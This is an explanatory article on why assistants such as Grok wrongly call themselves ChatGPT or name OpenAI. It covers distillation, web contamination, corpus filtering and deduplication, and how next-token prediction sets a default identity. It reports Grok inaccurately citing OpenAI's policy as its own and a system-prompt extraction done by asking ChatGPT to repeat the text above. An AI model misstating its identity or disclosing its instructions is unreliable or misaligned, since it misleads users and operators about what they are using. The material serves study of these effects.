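# Why language models trained on web text say they are ChatGPT

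## Base models, assistants and the name a model gives itself

A language model is a program that continues text. An assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users in conversation. Most assistants give a name and a maker when a user asks who they are, and some give the wrong ones. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, assistants from other companies have introduced themselves as ChatGPT or named OpenAI as their maker. An identity claim is a model's statement of its own name or maker, whether true or false. A model could learn a false identity claim from the public web, because developers train their models on it and it now contains many of ChatGPT's answers. Observers nevertheless often take a false claim as proof that the developer copied ChatGPT.

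### Grok and OpenAI's policy

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023 for selected users of X, the social network that Musk owns. A wider rollout to paying subscribers in the United States followed in December, The Hindu reported, and users soon began posting odd answers. Jax Winterbourne, a security tester, had asked Grok for help with modifying malware. Grok refused because the request "goes against OpenAI's use case policy", and offered advice on protecting a system instead, according to Daily Dot (2023). Another user asked how to report an answer that seemed redundant, and Grok gave the email address of OpenAI's support team. OpenAI had not made Grok. xAI was promoting it as a "non-woke" rival to ChatGPT.

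Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied on X on 9 December. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) identifies him as a co-founder. He did not dispute the screenshots. "The web is full of ChatGPT outputs", he wrote, and xAI had "accidentally picked up some of them" while training Grok on a large amount of web data. He said that this had greatly surprised the company, that the problem was very rare and that future versions would not have it. He also said that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

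As one of Grok's developers, Babuschkin was well placed to know what had gone into it, but he also had reason to prefer an innocent explanation. His post gave no figures and did not describe the training data. His assurance about code was irrelevant, because one model can learn from another's answers without sharing any code with it.

Some people doubted him at once. Winterbourne replied that the behaviour was not rare and came up often when Grok was writing code. *Elon Musk's new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (Creative Collaboration, 2023) quotes an Ars Technica interview in which the AI researcher Simon Willison said he was "a bit suspicious". Willison had seen many freely downloadable models behave as if they were ChatGPT, and in every case somebody had tuned them on datasets of ChatGPT's answers. He thought it more likely that xAI had done the same than that the web alone was responsible.

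It was a fair inference from the models he had seen, but those models were a poor test of Babuschkin's explanation. Many of the downloadable models of 2023 were built on Meta's LLaMA, whose training text was largely older than ChatGPT, so they could show what tuning on ChatGPT's answers does but very little about what a web full of those answers would do by itself. The same article also objects that language models seldom repeat their training data word for word, so a few stray mentions of OpenAI's policies should not have surfaced in Grok. That objection is much weaker against boilerplate, the stock sentences that an assistant repeats across many answers, because a crawl may contain the same sentence many times.

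### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. The first produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large text corpus. Much of that corpus comes from web crawls, which are bulk copies of public web pages, such as those the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a forum argument in the style of its sources.

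A base model has no fixed role in a conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives an example in which a base model from the French company Mistral has to write the user's next line in a chat from WildChat-1M, a public collection of real conversations. The user had asked whether the assistant was "chatgpt 4", and the assistant had answered that it was an AI developed by OpenAI. The real user then asked which version it was. The base model wrote "How can we make you the me?", which is nearly nonsense but still an attempt at the user's line.

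Post-training, the second stage, turns a base model into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. Training by reward usually follows. The model generates answers, people or a scoring program rate them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more probable. If the example conversations include questions about identity, the model can learn a name at this stage. *Many Are My Names* (2026) includes a transcript in which Google's Gemma gives its name as Gemma and its maker as the Gemma team at Google DeepMind.

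How much of the assistant comes from pretraining and how much from post-training is an open question. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises one hypothesis, the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues, in which a base model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. In both accounts, post-training works with material from the corpus, and a corpus from after 2022 contains a good deal of text by or about ChatGPT.

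### How a conversation becomes text

After post-training, an assistant still works by predicting what comes next in one long text, so the software around it has to turn the conversation into such a text. The usual layout, which engineers call a chat template, begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or a company that builds on the model. A marker then opens the user's turn, the user's message follows, and the text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model adds one token after another until it produces an end-of-turn marker, and the software removes the markers and shows the user the reply. When the user writes again, the software adds the new message to the transcript and sends the whole transcript to the model.

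The assistant role is the speaker whose lines the model has to write in such a layout. The role doesn't require special markers. A tester can label the lines "User" and "Assistant" in plain text and give them to a base model, which will continue the dialogue as it would continue a play. Web pages where people have pasted their ChatGPT conversations have much the same format.

The format of a prompt affects how a model describes itself. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight fairly small base models with their post-trained versions, using prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. A judge model counted the answers that contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model". Disclaimers appeared in 12% of the base models' answers. For the post-trained versions, the figure was 36% when the prompt was plain text and 53% when it was in the chat template. The weights were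 the same in both conditions, so the 17-point difference comes from the template alone. The study didn't directly measure how often a model will claim to be ChatGPT, but its results are a good reason to check what text the model was given when looking at any screenshot of an identity claim.

System prompts matter at least as much, and a developer can change one in minutes without retraining the model. In February 2025, xAI's Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan reported that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

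### Why a model cannot look up its own name

A language model's weights contain no entry labelled "name" that it could look up. The text it receives does not include the file name under which the developer stores those weights, and usually does not include the product name that a customer types to reach it. Unless the system prompt supplies a name, the model predicts the answer to "who are you?" from its training, as it predicts any other text. The name and maker it gives when nothing in the prompt supplies them are its default identity.

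*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested whether models favour their own names in word-association tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so strongly on the ChatGPT website but not at all through the API, the interface by which other software calls the model. The researchers suspected that the system prompt caused the difference. When they asked the website's version to repeat the words above their message, it returned a text that began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". They had sent no system prompt through the API.

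They then asked the models four short questions, which were what AI model they were and which version of Claude, of Gemini and of GPT they were. Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini, so at least two of the questions had a false premise for any given model. On the website, GPT-4o corrected the false premise every time. Through the API, with no system prompt, supposedly the same model typically said it was based on GPT-4 when asked which AI model it was. When asked which version of Claude it was, it routinely said it was based on Claude 2.0. It denied being Claude only once in 20 attempts, and then wrongly said it was GPT-3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also typically accepted that it was Claude, and named Anthropic as its maker.

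The answer followed the wording of the question. The Claude 2.0 replies are therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on Claude. The same caution applies to a screenshot of another company's model claiming to be ChatGPT if the user first asked it which version of ChatGPT it was.

A single line of system prompt was enough to change which name GPT-4o associated with itself. Lehr and colleagues had the model sort words such as "I" and "mine" between the names GPT and Gemini. On average, 98% of its pairings tied GPT to the self when the prompt identified it correctly, compared with 6% when the prompt called it Gemini.

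Training can make the default identity much firmer than it was in GPT-4o. The same study put its four questions to four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, again with no system prompt. They named the right family of models in 314 of 320 trials. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, found that without a system prompt the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic also identified with their family, but did not reliably give their version or their tier within it. He suspects that published accounts of earlier models shape these answers more than anything in a model's own behaviour. A new model's exact name may hardly appear in text written before its release, whereas the names of its predecessors are common.

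### Distillation and web contamination

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* describes the commercial form, in which a company prompts a rival's public chatbot or API and trains a new model on the replies. For accusations of copying, distillation is deliberate when the developer itself collects a rival model's outputs for this purpose. Researchers at Stanford University did this openly in March 2023, when they made Alpaca by tuning a version of Meta's LLaMA on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

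Web contamination is AI-written text that enters a training corpus unintentionally, through crawled web pages. This is what Babuschkin was describing. His premise about the web was sound, and researchers have since measured the rise of ChatGPT's phrases in web crawls. That does not establish whether web contamination caused Grok's refusal.

Willison's alternative is that xAI may have taught Grok to follow instructions using a dataset of ChatGPT answers that other people had compiled. Anyone could download such datasets by late 2023. Because xAI would have chosen the text, this would be distillation using synthetic data (model-written text that a developer generates or selects on purpose for training) rather than web contamination. But xAI would not have collected anything from OpenAI itself. An outsider could not easily tell from the finished chatbot whether xAI had done this, used Alpaca's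 method, or picked up ChatGPT's answers by accident while crawling the web.

Musk's later testimony does not settle the question either. On 30 April 2026, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said under questioning that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026). He added that it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validating can mean more than training. *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* notes that American laboratories also use one another's models to test progress and assess safety, and neither use has to put a rival's text into a training set. As reported, Musk did not specify a version of Grok or a year. His testimony makes xAI's own account less convincing, but Babuschkin may still have been right about the Grok of December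 2023.

The same uncertainty arose again on a larger scale when OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. Both disputes raise the questions of how ChatGPT became the default identity of models that OpenAI did not make, and what such a model's claim to be ChatGPT proves about how its developer trained it.

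## How ChatGPT's words get from web pages into training data

Babuschkin's explanation of Grok's refusal assumes that somebody posts a ChatGPT answer on a public page, a crawler copies the page, and a developer extracts the text, filters it, removes duplicates and trains a model on what remains. Text can drop out at any of these steps. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents them for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Few developers of commercial models publish as much detail. xAI's methods may have differed from FineWeb's, but FineWeb shows what ordinary filtering does to a sentence such as "As an AI language model developed by OpenAI".

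### Pages that carry the name

Most text that people produce with ChatGPT does not mention ChatGPT, so someone who posts a product description written by ChatGPT will usually add its style to the web without its name. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) looked for phrases left over from the conversation with the model in a public benchmark for AI-text detectors. The benchmark has 56,000 entries from four models, in genres such as abstracts, reviews and news articles. About 95% of the texts from Anthropic's Claude-instant contained an opening such as "Here is". Refusals, a category that includes the phrase "just a language model", appeared in 1,703 texts from Google's PaLM but in only six of the roughly 14,000 from ChatGPT.

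ChatGPT's name gets into web pages when people paste its disclaimer along with the rest of its answer, which is most likely where nobody reads the text before it goes online. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-written text, cites a tracker of 1,254 "unreliable AI-generated news" sites. More people read academic papers before publication, but *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimated that around 10% of papers from 2024, or hundreds of thousands, show signs of a language model, mostly in their style. We can't tell from either figure how many of these pages still contain a disclaimer.

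Conversation transcripts are more explicit. In the WildChat-1M exchange about "chatgpt 4", the assistant names OpenAI as its developer. A model developer would have to download the WildChat dataset on purpose, but people also paste such exchanges into forums and blogs, where a crawler can find them.

Journalists and researchers add the name to web pages without using ChatGPT. The Daily Dot's article about Grok reproduces the refusal that cites OpenAI's use case policy, so any later crawl that includes the article contains another copy of the sentence. Links can contain the name too. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, directed a user to an OpenAI developer link. iFlytek blamed a common dataset that included such links. This explanation, like Babuschkin's, is a developer's account of its own model.

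Web pages also contain instructions written for ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues got a line beginning "You are ChatGPT" from the ChatGPT website and included it in their paper. Programmers put similar lines into example code and collections of prompts. In these lines, the name "ChatGPT" appears where a system prompt would normally give a model its name, and a model can be trained on them.

### Crawling and extraction

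Common Crawl releases a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot contained 2.7 billion pages, which is still a small part of the web. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes the main crawl engineer as calling the claim that Common Crawl contains the entire web "absolutely not true". Pages behind a login or a paywall are probably scarce in it. A ChatGPT answer in a private chat group will not normally reach a snapshot, but one in a public forum may appear in several because the crawler revisits old pages.

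A raw web page is mostly code for menus, layout and advertising. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much menu text. They instead used the program trafilatura to extract the main text from the original page, and small test models trained on the result scored better. Such extraction leaves a pasted ChatGPT answer mostly intact, because the answer is usually part of the main text.

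### Which filters catch it

To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed adult sites using a list of web addresses. They then scored each page with a language classifier and kept those with an English score of at least 0.65. ChatGPT's English answers easily pass this filter, which removes its answers in other languages along with all other non-English text.

The next filters are rules about the form of a text. Besides rules from older corpora, the team added three of its own, which together removed about 22% of the tokens. These three rules removed a page if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters were in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. Such rules are good at catching keyword lists and broken layouts. ChatGPT writes complete sentences with full stops, so a spam site full of its articles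 does well on these measures. Transcripts with many one-line turns and pages that keep repeating one disclaimer are more likely to be removed.

FineWeb drops any page that contains a curly bracket, a rule it took from the older corpus C4. Curly brackets are common in program code, so the rule would remove many pages, including prompt collections, where "You are ChatGPT" appears in example code. However, developers generally add code from other sources, as FineWeb's documentation advises, so the sentence can still enter the training data. Another C4 rule removes lines with terms-of-use or cookie-policy statements, but Grok's phrase, "OpenAI's use case policy", contains neither.

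Quality classifiers are much stricter. For a smaller corpus called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small model to predict these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed 92% of the data. The classifier favours subjects such as education and history over business and entertainment. This filter would probably remove a shop page with a stray disclaimer in a review, but ChatGPT's explanation of photosynthesis has a good chance of staying, even if it ends by mentioning that an AI wrote it.

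Some classifiers may even select for the format of a chatbot's answer. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that NVIDIA built from Common Crawl using three classifiers. One of them, from an earlier project called DCLM, was trained with instruction-formatted data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply as its examples of good text. Pages with pasted ChatGPT answers have much in common with both, but the paper does not test how highly the classifier rates such pages.

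Su and colleagues also found that the usual rules removed about 18% of the tokens that a classifier rated as high quality, so they stopped applying the rules to any page that scored highly on at least one of the three classifiers. Fluent AI prose can therefore bypass the rules in a pipeline like this.

### Why removing duplicates leaves the boilerplate

A disclaimer that appears on thousands of pages looks like an easy target for deduplication, the removal of repeated text. FineWeb's method, MinHash, compares whole pages, though. It breaks each page into all its runs of five consecutive words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any group agree. If *s* is the fraction of the two pages' combined runs that both contain, the probability of a match is

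1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

The probability of a match is 92% at *s* = 0.8 and 56% at *s* = 0.7. If two 500-word pages have only a 15-word disclaimer in common, they share 11 of their 981 distinct five-word runs, so *s* is about 0.01 and the probability of a match is practically zero. The method therefore removes copies of the same page but leaves thousands of different pages that contain the same disclaimer.

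Penedo and colleagues also deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online could enter FineWeb once for every snapshot in which it appeared. They first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, but this cut as much as 90% of the text from the oldest snapshots, and models trained on the remaining text did little better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

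Comparing individual lines would be more effective against boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues tried keeping a single copy of every repeated line, but abandoned this because it removed 77.8% of the tokens and made their test models worse. Meta used a milder version for Llama 3, whose training data ran to the end of 2023. It removed lines that appeared more than six times in each batch of 30 million documents, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A disclaimer on its own line could quickly exceed that limit, but the same words at the start of a longer paragraph would survive, because the paragraph counts as one line and the rest of it differs from page to page. Su and colleagues removed repeated strings as well as similar pages. Removing repeated strings can delete part of a paragraph if the repeated passage is long enough.

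### FineWeb's seven phrases

The best-known evidence that ChatGPT's language gets into web crawls came from an attempt to explain something else. Hugging Face had noticed that some snapshots produced better models than others. It trained two small models on each of the 96 snapshots, 192 in all, and the last few snapshots did especially well. Its researchers wondered whether text from ChatGPT might be part of the reason. They knew of no foolproof way to detect such text, so they measured how often seven phrases that ChatGPT commonly uses appeared in each snapshot:

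- "as a large language model"
- "certainly!"
- "delve"
- "dive into"
- "intertwined"
- "it's important to note"
- "rich tapestry"

The frequency stayed roughly constant until snapshot 2023-14 and rose steeply after it. The label refers to the fourteenth week of 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. Some delay is to be expected, since people needed time to publish ChatGPT's answers and a snapshot contains many older pages.

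Hugging Face pointed out that people also write these phrases and that many ChatGPT answers contain none of them. Its argument rests on the rise in their frequency, which should have stayed roughly the same if the amount of AI-written text had not changed. It is hard to think of another reason for such a steep rise so soon after ChatGPT's release. But one cannot calculate the number of AI-written pages from this measurement, or separate ChatGPT's text from that of other assistants that use similar phrases.

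It is also limited evidence about identity, because six of the seven phrases are only style. A model can learn to write "rich tapestry" from ChatGPT without learning anything about who is speaking. The remaining phrase, "as a large language model", presents the speaker as an AI but doesn't name ChatGPT or OpenAI. Hugging Face reported one combined measure for all seven phrases, so even that phrase may have contributed little to the rise.

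A direct count of "as an AI language model" or "trained by OpenAI" would be more useful. Jiacheng Liu's doctoral thesis at the University of Washington describes a tool that could do this, infini-gram, which counts exact strings in four open training corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. Nobody appears to have published counts of these two phrases for each web snapshot. The choice of corpus would matter because C4, which is still in common use, comes from a 2019 snapshot and cannot contain text from ChatGPT.

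Someone would also have to separate real disclaimers from remarks about them. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) faced this problem on a small scale when it used a language model to search a synthetic dataset of users' messages for leftover phrases such as "As an AI language model." The model's instructions had to explain that a user who asks the assistant to leave out "the usual 'As an AI' disclaimer" is writing in a human voice.

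### How much of the web is AI-written

FineWeb's measurement ends with the snapshots of early 2024. Later estimates use detectors, which are programs that estimate from a text whether a language model wrote it. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sampled English-language pages from Common Crawl, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages in all languages. Graphite looked only at articles (reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). Researchers from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University studied new websites (summarised in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*).

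| Source | Sample | Detector | AI-written or AI-edited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, in Axios | 55,400 English articles and listicles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About half of new articles since early 2025 (mainly AI-written) |
| Imperial College and others, in The Decoder | English websites in the Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
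| Pew Research Center | 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, in July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with a correction for errors | About 24% of all pages with at least 500 characters of text, in August 2026 |

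Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the choice of pages. New pages contain far more AI text than old ones, and a crawl contains both. Pew's 35% comes only from pages with a publication date, which made up 10% to 15% of its samples and may not be typical. Among all the English pages in Pew's July 2026 sample, the figure was roughly 10%, according to The Next Web (2026).

That 10% is harder to reconcile with the estimate by Visokay and colleagues, who estimated the share at 33% for pages only in English and 20% for pages in English and another language. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Page length may explain part of the difference. Pew mentions no minimum, but Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of captures in Common Crawl passed that test. They also adjusted for AI text that the detector misses.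 If none of Pew's flagged pages were short, its 10% would become about 17% of the longer pages. Dividing that by the detector's success rate of roughly 73% on English AI text gives 24%. This rough calculation ignores false alarms, but it closes most of the gap.

Open Pangram's errors are large enough to matter. Visokay and colleagues ran it on web snapshots from before 2022, which should have contained almost no AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. A commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 pages from the same period, which suggests that nearly all of Open Pangram's flags were false alarms. The researchers used these old pages to estimate how many false alarms to subtract from later counts. In languages other than English, the main problem is missed AI text, since Open Pangram caught only 36% of it in the tests.

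Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3 agreed on 96% of pages, but both detectors come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. Dingfelder and Riess found that another detector, trained on uncleaned benchmark texts, relied heavily on leftover openings such as "Here is a 10 sentence abstract", which made it easy to fool. A detector like that would overcount pages with boilerplate and miss pages where somebody had removed it. The estimates in the table come from other detectors, so this finding is only a reason to treat them with care. They are much more reliable for showing a trend across millions of pages than for identifying who or what wrote any one page.

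The trend also gives a rough idea of how far AI text had spread by the time of the Grok dispute. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI-written share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025. At an even pace, it would have risen by only three or four points by November 2023, when xAI launched Grok. A small share can still be enough to lead a model to call itself ChatGPT if most of the text in which an AI introduces itself comes from ChatGPT. The share also varies by domain. In August 2026 it was estimated at about 30% for .com pages and 6% for .edu pages, so a corpus that favours university pages would contain less AI text than the crawl as a whole.

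These percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT's name appears. They include text from every language model, and most of that text doesn't name an assistant. They also leave out human-written articles about ChatGPT, which often name it.

### Filtering the phrases on purpose

A developer could search its crawl for ChatGPT's stock phrases and delete the matches. FineWeb's published recipe has no such step, and neither does Nemotron-CC's for text from the web. Hugging Face had little reason to add one, because the snapshots with the most ChatGPT phrases had produced some of its best models. It concluded that such text did no drastic harm to models of the size it tested. Its benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, and a model can score well on those while giving the wrong name for itself. Other companies may filter the phrases without announcing it, since developers often treat data preparation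 as a trade secret. Babuschkin did not explain how xAI would keep the problem out of later versions of Grok. DeepSeek has said that its crawl contained answers from OpenAI's models.

The closest published large-scale experiment to filtering ChatGPT's words out of training data is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. The researchers used a list of terms to remove discussion of AI, along with hostile references to intelligent machines such as the fictional HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They replaced it with other pages from the same corpus and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the result. A list limited to ChatGPT and its disclaimers would presumably flag much less, so the loss of data is not a strong argument against trying one. The experiment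 did not test what name the model gave itself.

### Synthetic data that developers add themselves

Developers also deliberately add model-written text to training corpora. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion come from web pages and 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Su and colleagues produced the synthetic part by giving crawled pages to Mistral's NeMo 12B model to rewrite. The model turned low-quality pages into cleaner prose in the style of Wikipedia, which yielded 336 billion tokens. It turned high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, rewritten passages, and questions with answers, which yielded about 1.5 trillion.

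The team then cleaned up Mistral's output by deleting incomplete results and those shorter than 50 tokens, and by removing openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". This is easier than cleaning a crawl, because the developer knows which text a model wrote, which model wrote it and what the prompt asked for. Ordinary web pages usually include no record of this.

About 30% of Nemotron-CC is therefore synthetic, and none of that 30% comes from a request to ChatGPT. Web contamination could be in the other 4.4 trillion tokens, and it could also pass into the synthetic text. If a crawled page contains a ChatGPT disclaimer or an article about OpenAI, Mistral's model may repeat the name when it rewrites the page as a summary or as questions and answers. The rewritten text would then associate an AI assistant with ChatGPT even though NVIDIA never requested text from OpenAI's models. Other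 developers can download the corpus and train on both kinds of text.

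## How predicting the next word produces a default identity

Passages where an AI states its name are a tiny part of any web corpus, but they can still determine what a finished assistant calls itself. This is because a language model learns what tends to follow a particular stretch of text, and the amount of unrelated text in the corpus hardly affects what it learns.

### Why the size of the corpus drops out

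During pretraining, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce one number, the average loss over the *N* tokens of the corpus:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the actual token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it, based on the tokens before it. The loss decreases as this probability increases.

Now take every place in the corpus where the same words *c* come before a name, such as "I am an AI assistant and my name is". Suppose there are *n* such places, and the name *a* comes next in *n*ₐ of them. Before the division by *N*, these places add −Σₐ *n*ₐ log *p*(*a* | *c*) to the loss. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the model can raise one name only by lowering another. The sum is smallest when *n*ₐ/*p*(*a* | *c*) is the same for every name, which gives

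*p*(*a* | *c*) = *n*ₐ/*n*.

This result depends on how often each name follows those words relative to the other names, not on the size of the corpus.

A real model only approximates the frequencies in its training text. Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so the model has to treat similar passages alike, and nobody decides in advance which ones count as similar. It also learns rare patterns less well than common ones, because each passage changes the weights only slightly. If an AI named itself in just five documents out of a billion, the model might learn no name at all. The total number of passages in which an AI names itself therefore matters a little, but it mostly affects whether the model learns a name, and has much less effect on which one.

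### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, 20,000 documents (0.002%) each contain one statement in which an AI names itself. The name is ChatGPT in 17,000 of them and that of a second assistant in the other 3,000. An AI therefore introduces itself as ChatGPT in only 17 of every million documents in the corpus. But when a text reaches the point where an AI is about to give its name, a model that has learned these proportions gives ChatGPT a probability of 17,000/20,000, or 85%.

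Adding another billion documents of old novels and court records would halve ChatGPT's share of the corpus but leave its probability at 85%. A quality filter that removed half of the self-introductions at random would also leave it at 85%. If a filter aimed at ChatGPT's disclaimers caught 90% of the 17,000 documents, 1,700 would remain, and ChatGPT's probability would fall to 1,700/4,700, or 36%. The second assistant would then become the default. A developer who only deletes ChatGPT's name may therefore end up with a model that gives another company's name.

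### How sampling sharpens the default

The model produces probabilities, and the software that runs it has to turn them into an actual token. Most software has a setting for this, the temperature *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and lower temperatures favour whatever was already likely. With two candidate names and a temperature of 0.7, ChatGPT's probability becomes

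0.85^(1/0.7) / (0.85^(1/0.7) + 0.15^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.92.

If the software always picks the most likely name, it answers "ChatGPT" 100% of the time. A temperature below 1 raises ChatGPT's share more when the remaining probability is split among several assistants. If ChatGPT started at 85% and three other assistants had 5% each, a temperature of 0.7 would raise ChatGPT to 95%.

When the software always picks the most likely token, a screenshot of a model saying it is ChatGPT doesn't show how probable that answer was. A model that gives "ChatGPT" a probability of 55% and one that gives it 99% will answer identically, so a tester who asks 20 times learns no more than from asking once. If the model's weights are public, the tester can read the probabilities directly.

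The rest of the answer adds less evidence than it appears to. Once the reply contains "ChatGPT", the model predicts the next words partly from that name, and on the web "OpenAI" very often follows it. When a reply gives the name, the right maker and a plausible version number, the name may have led the model to produce the other two.

### Another language, another default

The text before the name includes the user's question, so the language of the question can change the answer. Suppose the 20,000 documents in the example were all in English, and the corpus also contains 1,000 Chinese documents in which an AI names itself, 300 as ChatGPT and 700 as Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese company Baidu. Someone who asks in Chinese would get Wenxin with a probability of 70%, or 77% at a temperature of 0.7. In English, the same model would still call itself ChatGPT. The combined figure for both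 languages, 82% for ChatGPT, would not show this difference.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* lists a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. One reported case can't show that the names in Chinese web text were the cause, because Google may instead have used Chinese training data that contained Wenxin's answers. But it does show that a model's default identity can differ between languages.

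The split would be less clean in practice than in the example, because a model uses the same weights for all languages. English passages also influence its Chinese answers, probably most where there are few Chinese passages.

### Phrase completion or character inference

The frequency of the name "ChatGPT" in web text explains why a model is likely to give it, but not what the model has learned. It may have learned only a common phrase. "As an AI language model developed by OpenAI" appears many times on web pages, so a model that has produced the first seven words is likely to add the eighth, just as it would add "York" after "New". In that case, the model would associate the name with particular wordings. It could introduce itself correctly and still cite OpenAI's policy in a refusal, because refusals and introductions begin with different words.

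The other account is that the model infers which character is speaking and continues as that character would. *llms roleplay characters*, an introductory essay on the subject, gives the example of a half-finished review of a moisturiser. To finish it well, a reader would form a picture of the reviewer, who has dry skin and probably spends a lot of time on skincare forums. A base model has to do something comparable to predict the next word. In symbols, with *k* standing for each possible speaker,

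*p*(*a* | *c*) = Σₖ *p*(*k* | *c*) *p*(*a* | *k*, *c*).

The equation describes prediction as two steps, estimating who the speaker might be and then what each possible speaker would say. It is true of any set of probabilities, so experiments are needed to tell whether a network calculates anything like its right-hand side.

If it does, then a reply's manner is evidence of who is speaking. In the invented corpus, ChatGPT leads the second assistant by 17 to 3. If a reply opens with a cautious paragraph of a kind that ChatGPT writes three times as often as the second assistant, the odds rise to 17 to 1, and the probability that the speaker is ChatGPT rises from 85% to 94%, even if the paragraph contains no stock phrase. Identity also affects manner. Once a model gives ChatGPT a high enough probability of being the speaker, it will take on ChatGPT's name, manner and habits of refusal together.

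Grok's refusal fits both accounts. "OpenAI's use case policy" may have been the usual phrase after "goes against" in its training text. Or the request for malware may have led Grok to write as a cautious AI assistant, which in text from 2023 was nearly always ChatGPT. If models only complete phrases, developers should be able to mostly solve the problem by deleting the boilerplate from the corpus. If models infer characters, deleting it would help less, because much of the association would survive in news articles about ChatGPT and in answers written in its style.

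Some of models' habits look more like phrase completion. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that assistants give bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles. It also describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and corrected itself in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and favour character inference, think the model was trying and failing to combine contradictory beliefs about its character. A simpler explanation is that it had a strong habit of starting such answers with "No".

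### "the void"

Character inference has difficulty explaining the earliest assistants, because their training text did not contain the character they were supposed to play. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers made a rudimentary assistant by showing a base model fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant and letting it continue a new one. No such assistant existed at the time, and the science-fiction robots and simple customer-service bots in the training text did not talk like the one in the examples.

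*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, starts from this point. It argues that developers asked models to predict a character they had barely described, so the models had to supply the rest. Text about the resulting chatbots then appeared on the web and in later training data, from which the next models learned what an AI assistant is like. In the discussion that followed the essay, nostalgebraist wrote that most or all of the striking qualities of assistants were either chosen by people early on or came from the models' attempts "to fill in the details we didn't specify".

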